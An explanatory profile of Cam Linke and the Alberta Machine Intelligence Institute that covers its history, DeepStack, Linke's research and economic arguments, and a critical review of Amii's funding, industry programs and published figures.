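# Cam Linke and the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii)

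## Amii from 2002 to Linke's appointment

Cam Linke is the chief executive of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), a non-profit in Edmonton. Amii is one of Canada's three national artificial intelligence (AI) institutes, alongside Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. It funds research at the University of Alberta, advises companies that want to use AI, and trains workers and the public. Amii's *About* page lists it as a partner in the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a federal body.

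Linke has held the post since November 2019. He leads a partly publicly funded organisation, and the role gives him a public platform. In May 2026, at Amii's sold-out annual conference, Upper Bound, he advised founders on how to win over investors, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Tech Roundup* (2026). In September, Nichols (2026) interviewed him in *Q&A* about Canada's national AI literacy initiative. Much of what gives Amii its standing predates his tenure, and some of it predates the name Amii.

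### The endowment and the research centre

The money came before the institute. In February 2000, Alberta's legislature took up a bill to create a science and engineering research endowment, with an initial transfer of $500 million from the provincial treasury (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2000; sums are in Canadian dollars). On 7 March, a government member told the legislature that the fund would help the province's universities attract top scientists. He feared that Alberta might otherwise remain "a perpetual hewer of wood and drawer of water" (Alberta Hansard, 2000).

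The foundation that spent the income became known as the Alberta Ingenuity Fund. According to Edmonton Global, the region's investment agency, one of the fund's early programs was a competition to set up research groups in promising fields, and one of the resulting groups was the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning (AICML). Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs improve from data or experience instead of following rules written by a person. Greiner (2002), in *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning*, announced the centre on 16 October 2002. It would begin with bioinformatics and computer games, and it was hiring at "essentially EVERY level", from master's students to endowed chairs. Amii's *Machine Learning Excellence* (2022) lists the founders as Russ Greiner, Randy Goebel, Rob Holte and Jonathan Schaeffer.

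Kirk Rockwell, Amii's chief operating officer, told Edmonton Global that Alberta could recruit early because few people took machine learning seriously in 2002, and that a critical mass of good colleagues later kept researchers from leaving for Silicon Valley. Rockwell has an obvious interest in the case for public funding, but he did not say that nothing would have happened without the provincial money. The university's computing science department had worked on AI for decades before the centre existed, so the endowment strengthened an already strong field there.

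The most important recruit was Richard Sutton, who moved from the United States in 2003. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward over time. The system receives only a number indicating how well it is doing, not the right answer, and has to work out which of its earlier actions contributed to that result. Sutton said he came for the people, the position and the politics. By politics he meant his unease with the Bush administration and with the military slant of American AI funding. He founded a reinforcement learning laboratory at the university, later became Amii's chief scientific advisor, and has since won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The University of Alberta's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute* page describes Amii as one of the largest centres for reinforcement learning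 in the world.

The province later brought the centre under a different agency, Alberta Innovates, and "Innovates" replaced "Ingenuity" in its title, leaving the initials unchanged. Amii's own pages give different dates for the next change of name. Murray (2016), in *AICML and Amii Collaboration*, introduced the Amii brand and website on 16 November 2016, when the institute was still part of the university. Amii's *Origin Story* dates the rebranding to 2017, together with the launch as a non-profit. The two accounts are consistent if the institute adopted the name in 2016 and became a separate organisation in 2017.

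### DeepStack

By then, much of the centre's reputation came from its work on games. Its researchers solved checkers in 2007, and in 2015 they produced a program that played an essentially perfect game of heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) put the no-limit form at more than $10^{160}$ decision points, compared with fewer than $10^{14}$ for the limit game.

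Poker is difficult for computers because of its hidden cards as well as its size. A chess program can search forward from the position on the board, but in poker each player holds two cards that the other cannot see, so the value of a position depends on what each player probably holds. The betting offers evidence of those cards, but interpreting a bet depends on what the bettor expects the opponent to infer from it. Earlier programs computed a complete strategy in advance for a drastically simplified game, then translated real hands into it. One of them, Claudico, lost heavily to professionals in 2015.

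DeepStack works out each action as it plays and never computes a complete strategy. It keeps two lists during each hand. One is its "range", the probability that it would hold each possible pair of cards given how it has bet so far. The other records, for every pair the opponent might hold, a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with it. On its turn, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, with only a few options at each point: fold, call, two or three sizes of bet, or all-in. It cuts the tree off a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth to each player at that point. The researchers had trained the network on millions of randomly generated poker situations, none of them from human games.

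The program plays against itself repeatedly inside this small tree, shifting probability towards the actions that would have done better. Its strategy approaches an equilibrium, which does as well as possible against an opponent who knows it and responds perfectly. DeepStack draws its action from the resulting probabilities, updates the two lists, then discards the strategy and computes a new one at the next decision. Each calculation takes under five seconds on one graphics card.

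A theorem limits how much a perfect opponent can gain against the method. If the network's errors stay below $\epsilon$ and the solver runs for $T$ rounds, the gain is less than $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game. Better estimates and more computation can therefore bring the play arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The program that actually played considered only a short list of bets, which the researchers acknowledged breaks this guarantee, so the evidence for its strength comes from testing.

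The researchers tested DeepStack in November and December 2016 against 33 professionals from 17 countries, over 44,852 hands. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand. Professionals regard 50 as a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. DeepStack won an average of 492, or 486 after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck of the deal. Only 11 of the 33 professionals finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

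The margin is too large to be luck. The quality of the opposition is easier to question, because the players had described themselves as professionals when they signed up, and only the top three would win prize money, so anyone who fell behind early had little financial reason to concentrate. Moravčík and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on the players, using a program designed to find weaknesses in poker strategies. It could win more than 3,000 per hand from leading programs of the older kind, but it found nothing to exploit in DeepStack.

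The University of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence at the U of A* page describes DeepStack as the first system to beat professionals at this game. The dates support that claim, but DeepStack was first by only weeks. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in two-player poker in January 2017. *Science* published the DeepStack paper on 2 March. Alberta Innovates provided part of the funding through Amii.

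### A national institute with two jobs

On 22 March 2017, less than three weeks later, the federal government announced the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. It set aside $125 million over five years and put CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, in charge. CIFAR was to work through institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, and to fund the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, posts meant to attract leading researchers to Canadian universities and keep them there. That December, Smith (2017) wrote that the institutes were to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students in return.

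Amii changed its legal form that same year. Amii's *Media Release* (2017), issued the day after the announcement, still placed the institute at the university, with Cameron Schuler as executive director. By 27 November, CIFAR (2017) called all three institutes "newly established". Alberta Innovates contributed nearly $2 million to the conversion, on top of the provincial money that had supported the centre since 2002.

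The new organisation was also meant to help turn research into commercial use. The University of Alberta describes it as a non-profit arm, spun out as part of the federal strategy to turn scientific work into industrial applications. Alberta Innovates' *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute* page describes Amii's mandate as building scientific capacity and translating it into commercial use across the province's economy. The Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page, however, describes the first phase, from 2017 to 2022, mainly in terms of attracting and training researchers, and lists commercialisation as a pillar only in the second. So the push towards industry seems to have come at least as much from Alberta as from Ottawa.

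The split also makes Amii's leaders harder to judge. The professors stayed at the university, and the University of Alberta calls its own associated research centre a primary driver of Amii's research excellence. Amii pays for chairs, projects and administrative support. Its chief executive can help a group like DeepStack's with money and recruitment, but the group does the science itself. The chief executive is much more directly responsible for the advisory and training work.

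In 2017 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, chose Edmonton for its first research office abroad. In an interview with Business in Edmonton, Michael Bowling, who led the DeepStack group and was about to split his time between DeepMind and the university, traced the city's appeal to the provincial funding of 2002.

Amii's first chief executive, John Shillington, started on 1 October 2018. He had been vice-president of technology at Cybera, a non-profit technology agency. Amii's *Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute appoints John Shillington as CEO* (2018) lists four areas for him to work on: university research and training, AI capacity in Alberta companies, corporate research laboratories, and AI literacy in the workforce. Amii's interest in industry and AI literacy therefore predates Linke's appointment.

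In an interview published by Cybera (2019), Shillington described Amii's work with an energy brokerage that wanted to predict market fluctuations. Amii's scientists found no strong correlation in the firm's data, so they could not make the predictions. They worked instead on a less ambitious problem, getting information from the firm's chatbots into its forms. Amii was then receiving five to ten inquiries a day, more than it could handle, and had begun to pass some on to other Alberta organisations.

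### Linke's route to the post

Linke had been a product manager at Nexopia.com and chief executive of Touch Metric, and he co-founded Startup Edmonton, which supported the city's young technology companies. In 2012 he and Ken Bautista started Flightpath Ventures, a venture fund with ties to Startup Edmonton. Its early investments included the shoe company Poppy Barley, the news-alert company Samdesk and DrugBank, a drug-information business spun out of the University of Alberta, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Flightpath Ventures relaunches as members-only network* (2023).

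According to BetaKit's *Cam Linke joins Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute as CEO*, Linke joined Amii's board in 2015. Neither the Amii name nor the non-profit existed that year, so this must mean the board of the university centre. He ran Amii as interim executive director from May 2018 until Shillington arrived that October.

He was also training as a researcher. Sutton and Adam White, a reinforcement learning researcher at the university and DeepMind, supervised his master's degree. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019), his main paper from this period, is about what a system should focus on when it has to learn many things at once and nothing outside it supplies a reward. One answer is to give the system an "intrinsic" reward, calculated from its own learning, and let it seek out whatever earns more. Researchers had proposed many such rewards over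 the decades, but nobody had compared them broadly in this kind of setting.

The test is deliberately simple, with a single situation and a handful of actions, each of which reveals one sample of one hidden quantity. A separate learner estimates each quantity. After each sample, the learner moves its estimate by $\alpha\delta$, where $\delta$ is the error and $\alpha$ is the step size, which sets how fast it learns. The aim is to keep the average error across all the learners low. In the simplest version, one quantity is constant, two vary randomly around a fixed average, and one drifts. A sensible system should soon stop sampling the constant, sample the noisy pair a little longer, and then mostly sample the drifting quantity, because it is the only one about which there is still something new to learn.

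Linke and colleagues tried 14 intrinsic rewards across more than 50,000 settings, with 200 runs of each. The simplest, Weight Change, was the most instructive. It is the size of the latest adjustment, $\alpha|\delta|$. It fails with a fixed step size because noise keeps producing errors, so the reward never fades and the system keeps observing the noise. The researchers then let each learner adjust its own step size, lowering it when errors keep flipping between positive and negative. The reward from the noisy quantities then fades because $\alpha$ shrinks, and the reward from the constant fades because $\delta$ goes to zero, leaving only the reward from the drifting quantity.

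In the four-action problem, this put Weight Change level with the best of the other rewards (an error of 0.108, against 0.109 and 0.110 for the next two). In a harder problem with eight actions, Weight Change had the lowest error of any reward tested, while some more elaborate rewards did worse than choosing at random. The researchers concluded that the field should focus on building better learners and keep the rewards simple. They did not know whether the idea would work in large systems, where actions have lasting consequences and the learners share what they learn.

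Five people wrote the paper, two of them with DeepMind affiliations, and Linke is the first author. It is narrow, technical work in the institute's main specialty, which is unusual for someone who had spent most of his career building companies.

Linke became chief executive in November 2019, thirteen months after Shillington had started. An undated fact sheet from around this time lists 22 primary researchers at Amii, 11 of them Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, and more than 25 staff and research associates. Amii did not publicly announce Linke's appointment until 15 April 2020, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Its *Media Release* (2020) described him as still studying under Sutton and White, and presented his appointment as part of Alberta's economic recovery.

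## Linke's strategy and the public money behind it

On 18 September 2020, Alberta's government announced support for the province's technology sector, and Linke used the occasion to explain Amii's purpose. He argued in *Thoughts on Amii's role in Alberta's economic recovery* (2020) that research produces skilled people, who attract employers and help existing businesses use AI. Amii had added 12 primary researchers since 2018, ten of whom had moved to Alberta to join. He said companies like DeepMind had set up in Edmonton to access this talent. Amii's alumni had also raised more than half a billion dollars in venture capital, though he did not say how much went to companies in Alberta.

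Skilled people can also leave, and Linke's later arguments are mostly about how to keep them. On 8 September 2025 he discussed the problem with Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, in a talk that Amii wrote up as *Canadian AI at a "hinge moment of history"* (2025). Linke said that if you pick a major company, "it is probably one of our alumni or another Canadian leading AI" there. He meant this as praise for Canadian research, but it also describes the problem, since so many major AI companies are foreign.

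Linke argues that new AI companies need capital and customers, and that people will go abroad to find them if Canada doesn't have enough of either. Canadian businesses are slow to adopt AI, which leaves startups with few buyers at home. He therefore thinks these businesses should use more AI and buy some of it from Canadian startups. "Nobody died from having too many customers," he said on a BetaKit podcast recorded at Amii's office, *Amii CEO Cam Linke says Canada's AI strategy requires customers* (2025).

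Linke accepts that Canada cannot match the United States in AI spending. Private AI investment there came to US$109.1 billion in 2024. He compared Canada's position to its preparations for the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver, when a program called Own the Podium concentrated money on winning medals, and said Canada could now "own the podium in AI". He also predicted, without offering a calculation, that the next ten years would produce ten more companies like Google and that Canada could create half of them.

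Linke explained the urgency in a March 2024 interview, Amii's *The Business of AI*. He argued that a company that invests early becomes more productive and gains more data and customers, all of which help it improve further. Small early steps compound, he said, until the early investors have "an almost insurmountable lead". He called the result a "K-shaped gap", after a chart in which two lines start together and then split, one going up and the other down. He said 14% of companies in the United States and 4% in Canada were actively using AI.

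Linke has an institutional interest in this argument. Amii sells training to companies that want to adopt AI, and the 2024 interview promoted an executive course that he led. When he appeared with Solomon, Amii and its partners were waiting for the minister to answer a large funding request. Linke's interest does not make the argument wrong, and much of it can be checked.

### Is Canada behind?

Canadian adoption has risen quickly since he gave those figures. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of firms had used AI in the past year to make products or provide services, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in spring 2024. The newest American figure, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), is 19.8%, but the two surveys use different questions.

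| | Canada, spring 2026 | United States, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Past 12 months | Past two weeks |
| Uses that count | Producing goods or delivering services | Any business function |
| All businesses | 19.2% | 19.8% |
| Larger businesses | 27.8% (100 or more employees) | 32% (100 to 249 employees); 37% (250 or more) |

A 12-month window raises the Canadian figure by including firms that tried AI once and stopped, while counting only AI used for goods and services lowers it by excluding companies that use AI just to draft emails. These numbers don't show which country is ahead, but they give no evidence of a gap of more than three to one.

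The gap may never have been that wide. Until November 2025, the American survey also asked about AI use in producing goods or services. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of American firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use was in line with that by the end of June. The official American rate was therefore still around 9% in mid-2025, more than a year after Linke put it at 14%. He gave no source for either number, and he may have taken them from surveys with different definitions.

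The gap looks more plausible among larger companies, where American use is somewhat higher even though the question covers only two weeks. This matters for Linke's argument because a large company can be a much more valuable customer for a startup than a small business.

None of these figures measures purchases from Canadian companies, either. A Calgary firm that subscribes to an American chatbot counts as an adopter even if it buys nothing from Canadian startups. Adoption could keep rising at its present rate without much easing the startups' shortage of customers. Buying from Canadian startups, as Linke advises, is therefore a separate step from adopting AI, and a harder one if the foreign product is better or cheaper.

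### Do early adopters keep their lead?

To test the K-shaped gap properly, a researcher would have to follow the same companies for years and compare early adopters with similar firms that waited. Otherwise it is hard to know whether AI made companies successful or successful companies bought it sooner. Each adoption survey covers only one point in time, so the surveys provide only suggestive evidence.

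Some of the American evidence fits Linke's view. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. These figures show a widening gap in AI use, but they do not measure whether AI is also widening the gap in profits or productivity.

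The Canadian figures fit less well. Businesses with one to four employees used AI slightly more than the average, at 19.9%. Only 15.0% of businesses more than 20 years old used it, compared with 25.0% of those between three and ten years old. If AI does give its users a lasting advantage, many young Canadian firms may overtake established ones.

Canadian use also tripled in two years, so companies can clearly still start late. Whether they can catch up probably depends on what gives early adopters their advantage. A company that has spent years collecting data nobody else holds may be very hard to overtake, but one that subscribed early to a product anyone can buy has less protection, because a latecomer can start with the current version. Linke's compounding argument is reasonable for the first company and much weaker for the second, and "almost insurmountable" goes well beyond the evidence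 for either.

Linke may also have misjudged what keeps companies from adopting AI. Business leaders tell him that they know AI will affect their industry but do not know where to start. In Statistics Canada's survey, however, 40.0% of businesses said AI was not relevant to them, while 13.4% named privacy and cybersecurity as a barrier and 10.6% named cost. Executives who talk to Amii have usually already decided that AI matters, so Linke hears less from those who think it does not. Training may still help, but it would first have to persuade these skeptics that AI is worth buying.

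### DeepMind leaves Edmonton

Linke's worry about talent was tested locally in January 2023, when DeepMind announced that it would close its Edmonton office. When it opened the office in 2017, DeepMind noted that nearly a dozen University of Alberta graduates had already joined the company. Linke had cited the office in 2020 as proof of what local talent could attract. Snyder (2023), in *Alphabet closure of DeepMind Alberta marks setback for province's AI sector*, reported the closure as a loss for Alberta.

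DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, was cutting 12,000 jobs. DeepMind kept its Montreal and Toronto offices, which were in Google-managed buildings, according to The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023). Edmonton was its only site outside a Google-managed building, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office*. DeepMind offered its engineers and researchers posts at other offices and laid off support staff.

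This supports half of Linke's case, since talent brought a famous employer to Edmonton but did not keep it there. The researchers could keep their jobs only by moving, but the offer to relocate does not prove that they left. Some also had a tie to the university, as Michael Bowling did when the office opened, and a university post is a good reason to stay.

More local customers would probably not have saved the DeepMind office, which did research for a global parent company and did not depend on selling AI to businesses in Alberta. Its closure exposed the risk of relying on a branch that head office could shut to save money. Companies with headquarters in Alberta would reduce that risk, which is the better argument for Linke's emphasis on startups.

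Evidence from elsewhere in Canada also suggests that startups and professors leave for different reasons. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the federal government says nearly 70% of Canadian-led startups end up with headquarters abroad, and gives the pursuit of customers and capital as one reason for moving to the United States. Linke's diagnosis is almost the same. The national institutes have told Ottawa that researchers are leaving for Elon Musk's xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and have blamed huge pay packages and aggressive foreign recruiting. A stronger market for Canadian startups would do little to keep a professor whom a foreign university wants to hire.

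### What Ottawa has provided

Linke joined the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence in April 2022 and was still a member in June 2026. The government had set up the council in 2019 to advise it on economic growth, research and Canadian values in AI. When Linke joined, its members included Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director, and Foteini Agrafioti, who led the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, according to Amii's *Cam Linke Joins National AI Advisory Council* (2022).

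The council already agreed with much of Linke's case before he joined. In 2020, its working group on commercialization called for more AI talent, more adoption by industry, more computing power and a larger national strategy. Linke's seat shows that Ottawa wanted his advice, but later agreement between his views and federal policy does not show that he caused the policy.

Some of the computing power arrived in 2025, when Amii and the University of Alberta launched Vulcan, a high-performance computing site. AI researchers need such machines to train large models and run many experiments at once. Vulcan is part of the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment, a project shared with Mila, the Vector Institute, Université Laval and the University of Toronto. It addresses a lack of computing power, which can lead researchers to leave and which Linke's argument about capital and customers does not cover.

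In July 2025, Amii, Mila, the Vector Institute and CIFAR jointly asked Solomon for $434 million, and the request was still before him that autumn. Hemmadi (2026) reported it in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, using documents obtained under access-to-information law. The four organizations wanted $186 million to extend the research chairs, $108 million for commercialization and adoption programs, $75 million for a venture fund and $65 million for administration. The existing federal money for those commercialization programs, up to $20 million for each institute, was due to expire in March 2026.

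To support the request, the institutes said that 1,856 firms had taken part in their programs and that three-quarters of them reported productivity gains, savings or other benefits. The firms chose to take part and judged the results themselves, so the figure does not show how they would have done without the help. The November 2025 budget did not include what the institutes had asked for.

The government gave a fuller answer on 4 June 2026, when the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched AI for All, the new national strategy. It contains $2.3 billion in spending, according to Swensrude (2026). The main commitments for the three institutes are about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and $130 million for commercialization programs, including support for researchers founding companies. The $130 million is more than the $108 million the institutes had requested under a similar heading, though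 the two sums may not cover the same activities or years.

Ottawa has not published Amii's share. An equal division of the commercialization money would give each institute about $43 million, but the strategy does not guarantee equal shares. Institutes can also negotiate their own funding. In September, Mila was still discussing "tens of millions" for work on open-source AI, according to BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026). Ottawa has separately chosen Amii to deliver its National AI Literacy Initiative.

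Linke welcomed the strategy in a statement Amii published the same day, saying "we can't afford to wait". The government plans to act as a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian technology companies, and it promised a $500 million fund to invest in growing ones. It will also distribute a further $500 million through regional agencies to support adoption and commercialization. Kervin (2026) reported in *Ottawa expands AI support across the Prairies* that by October Ottawa was expanding its support in the region, partly to help Canadian AI companies find customers.

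The strategy's target is for 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. The 12% figure was already out of date, as Statistics Canada published a figure of 19.2% a week after the launch. Reaching 60% from there would take a rise of about five percentage points a year, compared with seven in the past year. The last stretch may be much harder, because 40% of businesses call AI irrelevant to them. Unless the government can persuade some of those businesses otherwise, it would need practically all the others to use AI.

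### Alberta's $50 million

Five weeks after the federal launch, on 9 July 2026, Alberta promised Amii $50 million over five years. The sum comes from five ministries, as the Government of Alberta's *Putting Alberta's AI advantage to work* (2026) sets out:

- $15 million from Technology and Innovation
- $15 million from Advanced Education
- $10 million from Assisted Living and Social Services
- $5 million from Primary and Preventative Health Services
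- $5 million from Education and Childcare

The grant averages $10 million a year over five years. Alberta had put about $100 million into Amii and its predecessor since 2002, or roughly $4.2 million a year over 24 years, so the annual rate has more than doubled. Inflation accounts for part of the increase.

The ministries responsible for technology and universities are providing $30 million, which continues the province's long-standing interest in research, skills and new companies. The other $20 million, or 40%, comes from the ministries responsible for social services, primary health care and schools, which will presumably want help running their services. The health minister, Justin Wright, spoke of better screening, earlier detection and less paperwork. The 2002 centre had to recruit good scientists and let them work. Amii must now also be useful to clinics and schools, which requires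 staff who understand procurement, privacy and the daily routines of public employees.

In his statement on the grant, Linke lists startups, adoption by industry and the public sector, and AI literacy. These aims may conflict. If Amii helps ministries find and buy products from Alberta startups, the grant could create the customers he has been asking for. If Amii builds the tools itself, it could compete with those startups for public-sector business. The province has not publicly settled the question. It did not specify the applications, and Amii had not answered a request for details when BetaKit's *Alberta to invest $50 million into Amii over five years* (2026) appeared.

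Alberta shares Linke's worry about companies leaving. It also plans to use its new intellectual property office to keep inventions it funds under Alberta ownership and bring them to market in the province. A patent could then stay in Alberta even after its inventor leaves, which neither customers nor capital can guarantee.

A grant of this size is good evidence that the government trusts Amii and wants more AI in its own services. The province made the promise before the work began, so the grant doesn't show that those services will improve. It is also unclear from the grant how much Linke did to win the money. He leads Amii and had argued for years for much of what the grant will fund. But when Nate Glubish, the technology minister, explained the decision, he cited the "early bet" of more than two decades ago and Amii's researchers, naming only Richard Sutton.

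## Amii's industry and training programs and what its figures show

Company services and training programs are the part of Amii's work that Linke controls most directly. Most of the figures on them come from Amii or the governments that fund it, and they often count different things.

### From a workshop to a working model

Amii offers courses for managers who are still deciding what to do about AI, including the executive course that Linke has led. A company that wants to go further can spend about three months choosing a problem through the process described in Amii's *AI Strategy*. In three half-day sessions, Amii's experts and the company's staff review and rank more than 30 possible uses of AI. Amii then checks whether the company has suitable data for the top choice, what the project might be worth and what earlier research suggests. This check should catch problems like the one at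 Shillington's energy brokerage, whose data could not support the predictions it wanted.

Building the model takes another 12 to 15 months, according to Amii's *AI Development*. A "machine learning resident" works on it full time under the supervision of Amii's scientists. The client owns the result and can hire the resident at the end. Doing so gives the company someone who understands its new model and gives a trained specialist a reason to stay in Canada, which is what Linke wants. Amii sets the price project by project.

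Carson Integrated, an environmental consultancy in Edmonton, went through most of these steps. Amii (2026) published an account of the project in July. The company came to Amii with 20 years of survey and satellite data but no particular problem in mind, and the workshop led it to choose stream classification. Alberta sorts streams into five classes, based on factors such as width and whether they flow all year, and the class determines how close heavy machinery may come. To classify a stream, Carson's crews had to walk along it in remote forest and measure its width every 50 metres.

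Golnaz Mesbahi, the resident Amii hired for the project, cleaned the data and tested which features, including temperature, terrain ruggedness and tree height, best predicted a stream's class. The size of the catchment outlet, the low point where runoff collects near the end of a stream, proved especially useful. The finished model scores 70–75% on average. Carson uses it to warn clients what streams to expect and now sends crews mainly to places where the model's predictions are uncertain.

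Random guessing among five classes would be right 20% of the time, so the model has learned something. But Amii calls the 70–75% figure "confidence" in one place and "accuracy" in another. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its answer, while accuracy is how often the answer is right. Carson's method depends on the two matching. If the model assigns 90% confidence to streams it classifies correctly only 70% of the time, crews will skip field visits they should make, and a sensitive stream could get too narrow a buffer.

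Carson was satisfied enough to pay for other forestry companies to go through the strategy process. That is better evidence than a testimonial, although Amii does not say how much money or fieldwork Carson saved. Amii also does not say whether Carson hired Mesbahi, so it is unclear whether the company completed the last step, building an in-house team.

Amii now says it has worked with hundreds of companies. The fact sheet from around the time of Linke's appointment listed 49 formal industry partnerships and $2 million in service contracts, so the business has probably grown a lot under him. The number of clients doesn't show how many still use what they built, and Amii naturally publicizes its successes.

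### Startups and Upper Bound

Amii also helps companies develop products to sell. Amii's *Solve Pain Points with Data Points* (2026), a set of sponsored articles in *The Globe and Mail*, gives two examples. Visionstate sought help with its main product and found two more it could sell. ZeroSound, in Calgary, makes noise-cancelling panels that use reinforcement learning to adjust as the noise changes. The panels cut noise by about 15 decibels in tests, which Amii says could make a factory sound 60% quieter. The conversion is fair, since people hear a drop of 10 decibels as roughly a halving of loudness, but ZeroSound has yet to show that the panels can do this across a whole factory floor.

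The support also includes computing power. In September 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) highlighted nearly $19.7 million for computing at Amii, for its clients and researchers to use.

Startups can meet investors and customers at Upper Bound, the conference Amii runs in Edmonton each May. Enerva Energy Solutions, which makes AI tools for managing energy, began working with Amii at the 2025 conference and then paid for strategy and development work, according to Amii's *Live from Upper Bound 2026* (2026). Enerva has since brought its own clients to the conference and sponsored part of the program. At the 2026 event, the federal government announced $6.8 million for AI projects at five Alberta organizations.

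Attendance at Upper Bound grew from 475 in 2022, when it was called AI Week, to more than 3,000 in 2023 and more than 5,000 in 2024, according to Amii's *Upper Bound* page. Later totals are harder to compare. Amii announced over 6,000 attendees as the 2025 conference opened, but later gave a total of over 7,200 that included community events around the city. For 2026 it reports over 11,000, and Amii (2026) said before the event that this number included community-led events and visits by school classes.

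Attendance at the conference itself was probably closer to 8,000. The University of Victoria's *AMII Upper Bound AI Conference 2026* (2026), an attendee's account, gives that figure, and Amii uses "8,000+" to advertise the 2027 conference. That is about a third more than the 6,000 in 2025, while Amii's wider totals show growth of 53%. Either is strong growth for an event that sold out both years. The attendee found the 2026 talks more cautious and practical than the previous year's, with more attention to environmental impact and to people handing over too much of their thinking to AI.

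### Water treatment

Martha White and Adam White, both Amii fellows, founded RL Core to apply reinforcement learning to industrial plants. Small water treatment plants are a sensible place to start because remote communities struggle to recruit and keep technicians. The system continually adjusts a plant to keep it running between technicians' visits. In reinforcement learning terms, each adjustment is an action, and the reward would typically reflect aims such as clean water and low energy use.

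Amii says RL Core's system has managed "key processes" at plants in remote communities for two weeks at a time without human intervention. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported the project. By June 2026 RL Core was expanding into pulp and paper, mining and other industries, with sites in Saskatchewan, British Columbia, Arizona and Tennessee.

Two weeks is useful, but Amii also says that a technician may visit such a community only once a month, so the system would have to run about twice as long to cover the gap between visits. Amii does not say how many plants took part or how the water quality compared with normal operation. Ordinary automatic controllers can also run parts of a plant unattended, so to show the value of reinforcement learning, RL Core would need to compare its system with a well-tuned conventional controller at the same plant and count how often an operator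 had to step in. The expansion suggests that customers see some benefit, though it may include trials as well as permanent installations.

### The emergency-room scribe

An AI scribe transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a medical note. Ross Mitchell, an Amii fellow, worked on one for Alberta's emergency rooms in a project led by Jake Hayward, an emergency physician. In its response to the national strategy in June 2026, Amii said the scribe was already enabling doctors to see "up to 20% more patients per shift".

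Amii cited no study for this number, and two of its earlier statements gave no figure. In Amii's *AI in the ER*, Mitchell said the prototype had led to "more patients seen per shift", and a later announcement mentioned better patient flow.

The closest published study is *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, which covers the scribe's use at Alberta Health Services, the provincial health provider, from November 2024 to July 2025. The researchers automatically recorded when and how emergency physicians used it. These records can show that doctors adopted the tool, but not how many patients the same doctors would have seen without it. Adoption matters because commercial scribes cost from US$99 to more than US$600 per physician per month.

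To see 20% more patients in an eight-hour shift, a doctor would have to spend a sixth less time on each, which would free 80 minutes for the extra patients. The research review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a study of AI scribes at several sites that found a saving of 13.4 minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Doctors in that study saw about half an extra patient a week.

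Those doctors had scheduled appointments, and emergency physicians may have more paperwork that a scribe could save. According to the review, evidence from emergency departments is still limited. But emergency doctors also wait for beds, nurses and test results, which a scribe doesn't speed up. "Up to" weakens the claim further, because one doctor's best result would satisfy it. A typical gain of 20% therefore seems unlikely, though a smaller one is plausible.

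A better answer could come from the pilot at three hospitals in Edmonton and Red Deer. The University of Alberta's *AI scribe could help emergency docs save time and improve patient care* (2024) says the team planned to measure cost-effectiveness as well as use. Alberta Health Services expected the pilot to finish by June 2026 and said it would consider a larger project if the scribe succeeded, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024). By May 2025, however, Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) was reporting an expansion to over 850 emergency physicians. The early expansion made a good comparison harder because it left fewer doctors working without the scribe.

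The most convincing test would be to randomly assign shifts with or without the scribe and count the patients seen in each. It would also include checking the notes for mistakes, because AI scribes sometimes omit or invent details. Seeing more patients may not mean better care if the notes are less accurate.

### Who pays for the training

Amii's training programs now range from school classrooms to the energy industry. Four of them have a named outside funder and a published sum.

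| Program | Funder | Sum | Intended reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| School learning kits | Alberta | $2.7 million over three years | Teachers across the province |
| Energy workers | Federal government | $10.4 million | Nearly 6,000 workers |
| Post-secondary consortium | Google.org | $5 million | 125,000 students a year |
| National AI Literacy Initiative | Federal government | $13 million | Up to 1 million students, more than 50,000 educators and the general public |

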